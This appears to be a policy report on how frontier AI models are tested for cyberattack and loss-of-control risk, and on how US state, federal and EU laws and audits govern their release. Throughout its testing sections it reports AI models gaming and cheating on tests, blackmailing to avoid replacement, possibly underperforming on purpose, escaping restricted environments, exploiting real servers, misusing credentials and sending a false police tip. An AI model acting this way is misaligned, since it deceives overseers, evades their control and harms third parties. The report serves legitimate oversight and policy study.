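| The Last Ones | Complete a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network | Mythos Preview: 6 of 10 | Probably, since newer models always solve a harder range |
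| Cooling Tower | Attack an industrial control system | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 | Not as of May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Take over research systems in a hardened network | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 | Yes, in its present form |

### Real vulnerabilities and false successes

Evaluators can also test models on flaws in real software. ExploitBench, for example, gives a model a description of a known flaw and tests whether it can write a working attack. US and British evaluators used it on Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to publish the weights. They found the model significantly weaker than the leading models at cyber tasks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such a result can go out of date within a year. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Zero Energy results during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2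 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

A harder test is to have a model search current software for flaws that nobody has found. This tests a real attack skill directly instead of through a proxy, because an attacker could use a new flaw in widely used software. The results are difficult to score because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains. If a model finds none, it may be weak or it may have searched sound code.

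A model can also pass a cyber test by cheating. AISI checked five models for prohibited shortcuts and found them in 7.8% (Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of runs, according to The Decoder. NIST reports that in an earlier review of a 40-task benchmark, CAISI found that GPT-5 had looked up the solution online three times. These shortcuts inflate the measured skill at the intended task. Breaking the rules to reach a goal is also evidence about how a model behaves, so evaluators should record it separately instead of just discarding the run.

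Zero Energy fits the state laws' definition of a cyberattack fairly well, since the models acted without human direction. It does not measure help to a human attacker, which the FRONTIER Act would also cover. Nobody can convert a stolen credential into a figure for property damage, so a developer has to estimate separately how many organisations have similar networks and how much an intruder could destroy before someone noticed. OpenAI already puts both Astra models in its highest category of cyber risk, according to Diario TI. The case for releasing them therefore depends on safeguards, which AISI had switched off for this test.

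### Tests for loss of control

A model must be able to work independently for long periods before it could evade control in any lasting way, so evaluators test autonomy first. METR measures the length of software tasks that models can complete, much as AISI does for cyber tasks, and its results imply that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. When models were weak, such tests could rule out loss of control. Models that can spend 15 hours breaking into a hardened network are clearly capable of sustained independent action, so the evidence for their safety must come from how they behave.

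In its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes the danger as a model that uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions, for example by altering safety research results. Evaluators look for smaller versions of this behaviour by giving a model a task and an opportunity to cheat, lie or exceed its permissions, then counting how often it does.

In the best-known example, from 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it read emails suggesting that a newer model would replace it and found compromising information about the engineer responsible. The Decoder reports that the model threatened to reveal the information in 84% of runs. Bölling, in *Anthropic finds answer*, reports 96% for a 2025 test. Such rates depend heavily on the scenario, and this one left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The result shows that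 the model could resort to blackmail under pressure, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. That is encouraging for those scenarios, but a developer can train a model to pass a well-known test without changing how it behaves in unfamiliar situations.

*How we measure alignment* describes several methods that OpenAI combines. The company runs fixed tests for known problems, such as bypassing restrictions or misleading users, and monitors models as they do real work. It also has AI "auditors" try many variations of a situation to provoke new kinds of misbehaviour. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones.

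Fixed tests can miss behaviour that appears only over long tasks. *OpenAI briefly hit pause on a powerful AI model*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI disclosed such a case in July 2026. The company had suspended internal access to an unreleased model after it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. Researchers had told the model to post a result only on Slack, but it spent over an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then posted the result publicly on GitHub. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, retrained the model and restored access under closer monitoring.

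### When a model recognises the test

Test scenarios often contain clues that they are artificial, such as a company with too few emails or a secret that is too easy to find. A model that detects these clues may behave differently. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 generally became more compliant when it suspected a test, according to Upstox.

If a model can recognise when it is being tested, its results can look much better than they should. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it believes a situation is real. Its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.2 × 5%, or 1%. Similarly, if a model passes all 300 tests but recognises 240 of them, only the other 60 count as evidence about its behaviour in real use. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate there is about 5%, not the 1% that 300 unrecognised tests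 would give. If it recognised all 300, running more tests of the same kind would not help.

Evaluators do not know how many tests a model has recognised, because its output does not always show it. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 for this reason. The model's output had often included remarks that it was in a test, and the company expected that the model had also recognised other tests without any such remark, according to the system card quoted in Willison (2025).

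Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they are being evaluated, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model may take a warning less seriously if it thinks the situation is a puzzle. Models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the rates they measured were unreliable.

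In weapons and cyberattack tests, whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters mainly when it fails. A model cannot fake a working attack on a network, so a success is good evidence of ability as long as evaluators have ruled out cheating, but a failure may be deliberate. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic warned a model might underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Evaluators can partly guard against this by training the model further on the task, since an ability that appears after very little training was probably there already.

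More realistic tests would also help, but models keep getting better at spotting the remaining clues that a test is artificial. OpenAI notes that one generation of models may find a scenario convincing and the next may easily identify it as artificial. Testing in the real world is the most realistic option, but it has caused other problems.

### Evaluations that reached real systems

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open. The models treated the real systems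 as part of the exercise.

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but the total includes every run in which a model might have reached the internet, so the rate among runs that were actually connected could be much higher. The incidents also show the opposite of test recognition, because the models misidentified real situations as tests. A model that attacks anything it identifies as simulated can do real damage if its instructions are wrong.

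In August, AISI reported a similar problem in its own testing. It had deliberately given agents internet access, to match the tools an attacker would have, and some agents took sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most testing around the start of October.

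On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported further incidents, this time on public websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes them. When a university's online analysis tool returned an error, Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing its practice copy. Claude Mythos 5 used access tokens from a local government's property map to get data that normally costs money.

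In the most publicised case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

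Anthropic attributes most of this behaviour to persistence, with models working around obstacles instead of stopping when they could not finish a task as instructed. It considers the real-world impact minimal, and none of the incidents caused harm close to the scale described in the laws. They are still useful evidence because the websites were real and gave the models no artificial clues. However, a list of incidents cannot be used to estimate how common such behaviour is, and Anthropic is still reviewing transcripts.

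Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also moved some public benchmarks offline and stopped using others, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. When Anthropic tried new tools to detect and block unsafe actions, they stopped all the reported cases. The company is fixing training environments that had rewarded models for getting around restrictions.

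Suspending internet access was sensible, but it weakens the evidence in some respects. Attackers have internet access, so a model tested without it may seem less capable than it would be when an attacker uses it. Tests of behaviour have to simulate websites, which gives the model more chances to detect that they are fake. Evaluators could restore some realism by using detailed offline copies of websites, or by allowing access to a short list of approved sites under live monitoring.

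### How the three kinds of test compare

| | Weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest test to the harm | Novices do laboratory work with harmless materials | A model attacks a realistic network or finds flaws in real software | Evaluators observe a model during real work |
| Main gap | Obtaining materials and completing the whole process | Live defenders and the size of the damage | Rare behaviour when the stakes are high |
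| Main threat to reliability | Too few participants succeed | Cheating and errors in the set-up | The model recognises the test |
| How soon it dates | Within months, as new models appear | Within months, sometimes on first use | When models learn to spot the scenario |

Cyber tests resemble the actual harm most closely and give the clearest results. A model either obtains the credential or does not, and evaluators can repeat the attempt cheaply. But cyber tests also become outdated fastest. By AISI's February estimate, the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles in about five months, the time it took to build Zero Energy. A developer therefore cannot rely for long on a model's failure at such a test, though a success remains valid evidence of what that model can do.

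Tests for loss of control are the least reliable of the three, because a model can recognise the test and behave well for that reason. More funding would not solve this problem, though it would solve many of those in weapons and cyberattack testing by letting evaluators recruit more participants or build larger networks. Developers therefore need to combine loss-of-control tests with evidence from monitored internal use, where the tasks are real and developers can still shut the model down.

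Laboratory trials measure real skills, and participants have little reason to perform badly on purpose, but the trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, when several of the models they had tested were out of date. Few developers will hold back a model for that long, so a decision about a new model's biological risk will usually depend on written tests of that model and laboratory results for an older one.

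## What developers must do before releasing a model

The lightest legal duty on a developer is to publish a safety framework. Stricter duties are to follow that framework, publish each model's test results, report to a regulator and withhold a model that is too dangerous. The state laws impose all of these except the duty to withhold. The EU's Code of Practice includes that duty, but developers send most of the documents it requires to a regulator rather than publishing them.

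| Duty | SB 53, California | Amended RAISE Act, New York | Illinois act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 | Sent to the regulator, with a public summary where necessary |
| Follow the framework | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers, from 2028 | All signatories with covered models |
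| Publish assessment results at release | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Public summary where necessary |
| Report to a regulator | Incidents: all frontier developers. Internal risks: large ones | Incidents: all frontier developers. Internal risks and ownership: large ones | Incidents: all frontier developers. Ownership: large ones | Full report on each model by release |
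| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | No | No | No | Yes |

### The duties in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 (text at AGORA) requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how the developer reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model. New York and Illinois ask developers to cover nearly the same subjects.

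All three laws let developers choose their own tests and thresholds. One company could promise not to release a model that doubles novices' success at a dangerous laboratory step, and another could promise to consult experts and use its judgment. Both would have described their approach, but only the first would have made a promise that outsiders can check.

When releasing a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. A startup that has spent $280 million on computing but earns little revenue could therefore omit whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

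Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. In California and New York, they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

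Developers must report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office within the Department of Financial Services in New York, and both the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three states require developers to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

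New York and Illinois also prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the developer must renew it every two years. The statement contains nothing about the model's safety, and the developer must file it even if the model is harmless.

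### The EU's Model Report

A company that has signed the EU's Code judges a model against risk criteria it set in advance. It then explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report covers the tests, the safeguards, the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

The developer must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the EU market. A developer acting in good faith can submit the full version up to 15 business days later if it sends an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The developer can release the model before the AI Office has read or approved the report.

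The AI Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but the explicit commitment to hold back a model with unacceptable risks comes from the voluntary Code. A developer that has not signed the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. A developer that signs and then ignores its own criteria for acceptable risk would struggle to argue that it had mitigated the risk as the Act requires.

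### The release bans that legislators dropped

SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from offering a covered model to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm. The ban would also have applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The original RAISE Act also prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

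To apply that test, suppose a developer estimates that its model adds a 0.0009 chance per year of a biological attack that would kill 10,000 people. The expected toll is nine deaths a year. A court would have to decide whether the model's benefits made that risk reasonable. It would also have to trust the estimate. If the developer had underestimated the number of attackers by a factor of five, the expected toll would be 45 deaths a year.

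California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 did not revive its ban. New York's governor insisted on amendments that removed the RAISE Act's ban before it took effect. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the most demanding state bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Lobbying was part of the reason, at least in California. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that the technology industry's efforts weakened SB 53.

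The proposed FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. The bill would not prohibit risky releases in advance, and the "imminent" standard may be hard to meet before a release, when nobody has yet tried to misuse the model.

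On 4 December 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, proposed a stronger ban, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*. It would require independent safety testing before developers use or deploy advanced systems, and would prohibit the most dangerous ones. Because testing must come before use, the rule would apply while a model was still inside the company. The proposal has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

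### Disclosure or a ban

The main argument for disclosure is that nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards the law should require. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. A law based on the cyber tests of 2025, for instance, would now require developers to run tests that every leading model passes.

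Disclosure can also produce the evidence that legislators need to write better rules. Ziosi and colleagues defend a "trust but verify" approach, which comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that led to SB 53. If regulators misjudge what a company should disclose, the result is usually some wasted paperwork, whereas a mistaken ban could keep a useful medical or security tool off the market.

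The requirements are weak on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California does let employees sue if their company retaliates against them for raising concerns about catastrophic risk. Illinois also protects whistleblowers, but New York's act does not.

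Disclosure laws also give developers a reason to promise less, because a developer that publishes a precise threshold can break the law by crossing it. It is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to use its judgment. Public criticism may discourage vague frameworks, and regulators could publish guidance on how much detail they expect. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail among the choices California still has to make.

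Even full and honest disclosure does not stop a dangerous release, because California law lets a company release a high-risk model if its framework allows that level of risk. The company might face lawsuits and public anger, but both could come too late.

A ban addresses that case directly, but if the developer does the testing, a ban also gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. The developer must hold the model back if it finds a dangerous ability, but after a weak test it can say it saw no unreasonable risk. The Future of Life Institute's proposal addresses this by having independent testers do the work. The results would then depend heavily on who the testers were and whether they had enough time and access.

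Legislators could combine the two approaches by leaving most decisions to developers and prohibiting release only above a very high level of risk, where honest evaluators would seldom disagree. The state laws already create a weak version of this ban, because a developer whose framework rules out certain releases must follow that framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. Under SB 53, it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, so it could relax a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later.

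### A calendar for one release

Suppose a California software company with $2 billion in yearly revenue starts training its first frontier model on 1 February 2027. It plans to use 2 × 10^26 FLOP and to release the model in California, New York and the EU on 1 June. It has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

| Date in 2027 | Document | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Safety framework | The public |
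| 15 February | Notice that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP | European Commission |
| 22 March | Framework for the EU | AI Office |
| 1 May | Summary of any assessments of internal use | California |
| By 1 June | Disclosure statement | New York |
| 1 June | Transparency report | The public |
| 1 June | Model Report, or an interim version | AI Office |
| 22 June | Full Model Report, if the first was interim | AI Office |
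| 1 August | Next summary of any assessments of internal use | California and New York |
| 1 December | Six-month update of the Model Report, unless an exception applies | AI Office |

SB 53 does not set an exact date for a new developer's first framework, so the company cautiously assumes it needs one when training begins. In the EU, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. It must then finalise its EU framework within four weeks of that notification and at least two weeks before release, and send it to the AI Office within five business days of finalising it.

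The company can reuse much of this work. One framework and one transparency report can satisfy both states, and the company can build the Model Report from the same test results. It can't submit its Californian documents to the EU unchanged, however, because the Code also covers harmful manipulation and requires a fuller explanation of why the risks are acceptable.

Under this calendar, no authority has to approve the model before 1 June. The states may first see the results of the company's release assessment when the public does, and the AI Office may receive the Model Report on the same day. Officials would therefore probably find any serious error only after people had started using the model.

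Suppose that at noon on 8 July the company discovers an incident that meets every law's definition but poses no immediate danger to life. The company must report it to New York by noon on 11 July, a Sunday, and to California by 23 July. The Code's deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. The company would probably work to the shortest deadline and correct the first report later, which California explicitly allows.

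If the company also sold the model in Illinois, it would need a disclosure statement there before 1 June. Illinois would not require a framework or yearly audits until January 2028.

### Updates and internal use

In September, the company gives the model new tools for operating a computer. If the change is material, the EU's Code requires the company to finish a new assessment before the update. California and New York require a new transparency report if the model is "substantially modified", but the company decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its framework.

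That discretion matters because developers now update models often, and small increases in risk can add up without any single update requiring a new report. A better framework would compare each update with the last fully assessed version.

The state laws regulate internal use less strictly than release. A large developer's framework must cover internal use, but the transparency report is not due until release. Summaries of internal-use assessments submitted to California are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

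Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls could help an attacker or another company's model repeat the escape. But secrecy also means outsiders learn about internal risks only if the developer chooses to publish them, a whistleblower comes forward or something goes wrong in public. A company that uses its most capable model only internally never has to publish a transparency report for it.

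### Penalties

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish required documents, making false statements, failing to report incidents and departing from the developer's own framework. New York and Illinois can also charge a developer $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement.

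Three violations would cost a developer at most $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. Under the original RAISE Act, which set limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one, the same three violations could have cost $70 million. SB 1047 based its largest penalties on the cost of the compute used to train the model, with a limit of 10% of that cost for a first violation that caused harm or threatened public safety. For a model trained with $700 million of compute, the maximum would be $70 million.

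A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so a state fine alone is unlikely to make it delay an important release. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this developer, the maximum would be about $600 million. The European Commission can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

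The state laws may still influence large companies in other ways. A finding that a developer misled the public about catastrophic risk would worry customers and investors, and the attorney general's investigation could make embarrassing documents public. These consequences depend on someone noticing the violation and the state deciding to act.

### The record so far

In SB 53's first year, developers published their frameworks and transparency reports on their websites but sent incident reports and summaries of internal risks to the state in confidence. The Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly reports on incidents in January 2027, with only anonymised, aggregated information.

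The most detailed public accusation is against OpenAI, which the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges broke SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026). The framework commits the company to rating each new model from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project found no such ratings in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

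OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it describes as the foundation of its safety work, and had published the results. That is a reasonable partial answer on cyberattack risk, because OpenAI publicly placed Astra in its highest category for that risk. The missing rating looks more like OpenAI failing to follow its own format than trying to hide the danger.

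The accusation is stronger on loss of control because, as the Midas Project points out, the Preparedness Framework has no such category. If OpenAI assessed this risk under its newer framework, SB 53 required a summary in the transparency report. If OpenAI did not assess it, the company seems to have departed from the framework. OpenAI could still argue that a particular release was not a new or substantially modified frontier model, and outsiders may not have the compute figures to check. It is harder to accuse OpenAI of hiding a catastrophic risk by omitting a manipulation rating, since California's definition of such risks does not cover manipulation, though OpenAI did promise the rating.

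The case partly supports both sides of the argument about disclosure. The Midas Project could check OpenAI's system cards only because the company had published specific commitments. But a nonprofit did the checking, and the public learned of it through the press, much as ARI had predicted. The models were already on sale by then.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. It also alleges that OpenAI missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told the company. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during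 testing.

The state's two claims rest on older, general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California wants court orders, the profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant per violation. The state would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum fine under SB 53. The court orders may matter more, because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests models before release.

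OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Pusateri said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed technical and independent reports. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office considers the scope of the problem unclear because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

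The dispute shows a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. The law seldom requires a report when nobody is hurt, so a developer could lose control of its agents 80 times without having to report any of them. California's lawyers have had to subpoena the details. Ziosi and colleagues likewise conclude that the state must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Outside scorers are similarly limited because they can grade only what companies publish. The Midas Project's comparison can show whether OpenAI filled in the categories it promised, but not whether the tests behind a rating were sound. The Future of Life Institute grades developers in its AI Safety Index, most recently in summer 2026, but a good grade would not prove that a company had complied with any particular law.

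The European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since 2 August 2026, and four months is a short time to investigate a complex model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The AI Office can compare developers' evidence because it holds their full Model Reports, but outsiders cannot. Unless the office publishes its findings, the public will have to judge the European system mainly by its fines and withdrawals.

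## Testing by outside auditors and governments

An outsider can check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, judge whether that framework is good enough, or run new tests on the model. Politicians tend to call all three "independent evaluation", but each requires different skills and access, and a developer can do well on one and badly on another.

A hypothetical developer's framework requires special safeguards if a model doubles novices' success at the hardest laboratory step. An auditor would read the test records to find out whether the developer added the safeguards once the result crossed that threshold. Someone judging the framework's adequacy would ask whether doubling is a sensible threshold. A tester would give the model to new novices, or attack the safeguards, to check the developer's results.

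| Check | Access it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of compliance | The unredacted framework, test records, release decisions, interviews with staff | A framework that promises too little |
| Judgement of adequacy | All of that, plus threat models, risk estimates and evidence about safeguards | Mistakes in test results that the reviewer takes on trust |
| Fresh testing | The model, including a version with few safeguards, with its tools and written reasoning | Poor security or decision-making inside the company |

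An audit could probably settle the Midas Project's accusation that OpenAI skipped the ratings it had promised in its framework, because an auditor could ask to see the ratings.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only state that requires an outside audit. According to the National Law Review, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year, starting from 1 January 2028 or within 90 days of qualifying as a large frontier developer. The auditor must have demonstrated expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. It assesses the developer's internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send both to the state's emergency management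 agency and attorney general.

The audit reviews what a developer has already done, so a developer could release a model in February 2028 and receive its first audit report months later. The audit's main effect before a release is indirect, since staff who expect an auditor to read their records have more reason to run the promised tests and write down the results.

Auditors usually check a sample of records, which tends to catch common failures but miss rare ones. If a developer skipped a required step in 5% of several thousand test records, a random sample of 30 would include at least one failure about 79% of the time (1 − 0.95^30). If the developer skipped one crucial test out of 1,000, a sample of the same size would catch the omission only 3% of the time. A good auditor would therefore start with the riskiest models and the results closest to a threshold.

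The FRONTIER Act would require a similar yearly audit of developers in its "large" tier. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets timely access to staff, systems and unredacted documents. However, the developer may require the auditor to read the documents on the developer's premises and may forbid copying and note-taking, which would make it hard for anyone to check the auditor's work later.

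That text would also stop states from enforcing their audit requirements. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Trahan's office has said the bill would federalise the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Some companies would then face no audit requirement. For example, a company with $600 million in yearly revenue and $800 million in AI spending over three years would no longer have to be audited under Illinois law, and it would fall below the federal spending threshold. Broadband Breakfast reports that Trahan's November outline would fix this by keeping state laws that are more protective in force.

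### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

Developers in the bill's top tier would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, including risk from models the developer uses only internally.

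To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan describing the tests and methods it will use, how it will keep them current, and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary must find that the plan is adequate and that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. An IVO may subcontract specialised work, such as biological testing, but remains responsible for the result.

The IVO must report at least every six months. Suppose it submits a report on 1 March that finds a weak safeguard. The developer and the Under Secretary receive it on the same day, so the developer cannot negotiate changes to the final report before the Under Secretary sees it. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO what it will do about the problem. The IVO then has a week to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer must send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary,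 and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

If a later development, such as a new ability in the model, invalidates an earlier finding, the IVO has seven days to say so in a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether another IVO's findings can be reproduced.

An IVO's lead partner certifies that the report is accurate and complete, and that the IVO was qualified, had no conflicts of interest and followed the rules. The IVO does not certify that the model is safe. The developer could release a model without waiting for a favourable report. The bill requires the developer to respond to recommendations but not to carry them out, although the Under Secretary's regulations could require that.

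An IVO can lose its licence for misleading the government about its methods, departing from its plan, losing its independence or using obsolete tests. It can also lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, argues that licensing competing verifiers avoids fixing one testing method in law. It also wants verifiers to be held accountable for real-world outcomes. Competition could produce better tests, since a verifier could use a new test without waiting for Congress to approve it.

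However, real-world outcomes are a poor guide to how well an IVO assesses safeguards against rare catastrophes. If a careless IVO approves safeguards that leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is only about 1%, so its record over that decade would probably look the same as a careful IVO's. The government would learn more by having a second team repeat some assessments. The bill lets the Under Secretary order this but does not require a minimum number.

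The standard is also hard for a technical body to apply. Mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so an IVO with expertise in biological weapons must also estimate the model's value to medicine, business and the rest of society. An IVO could approve a fairly dangerous model because it expected large economic benefits.

### External evaluators in the EU

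Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must appoint qualified independent evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to doing their own tests. They must give the evaluators enough access, information and time, and must not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission.

The Code lets a developer skip outside testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A developer can also skip it if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified ones. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

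Without the second exception, a shortage of evaluators could block an otherwise acceptable release. But a developer could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered low pay or unattractive terms, so the AI Office should ask to see the pay and terms offered as well as the advertisement.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the work.

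The outside auditor's job is to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This most closely resembles a compliance audit. A monitoring system can operate as intended and still be too weak to catch a model that hides what it is doing. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the quoted passages contain no promise to publish them.

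Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, and these meetings could turn into something more formal. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that, before the accord, leading developers had proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

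The main appeal of self-regulation is speed. Six companies agreed to outside checks in September, while Congress was still debating drafts. The companies also accept that it may make sense to write these steps into law later.

Advocacy groups do not think companies should set the rules. In a letter to Senate leaders two weeks before the accord, ARI (2026) and other organisations asked for mandatory audits and binding government standards. They objected that voluntary commitments cover only what companies agree to. The accord partly addresses this objection by bringing in outsiders, but companies can still legally ignore an auditor's findings.

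### Government access before release

Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, developers may choose to give the government a model for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before its planned release.

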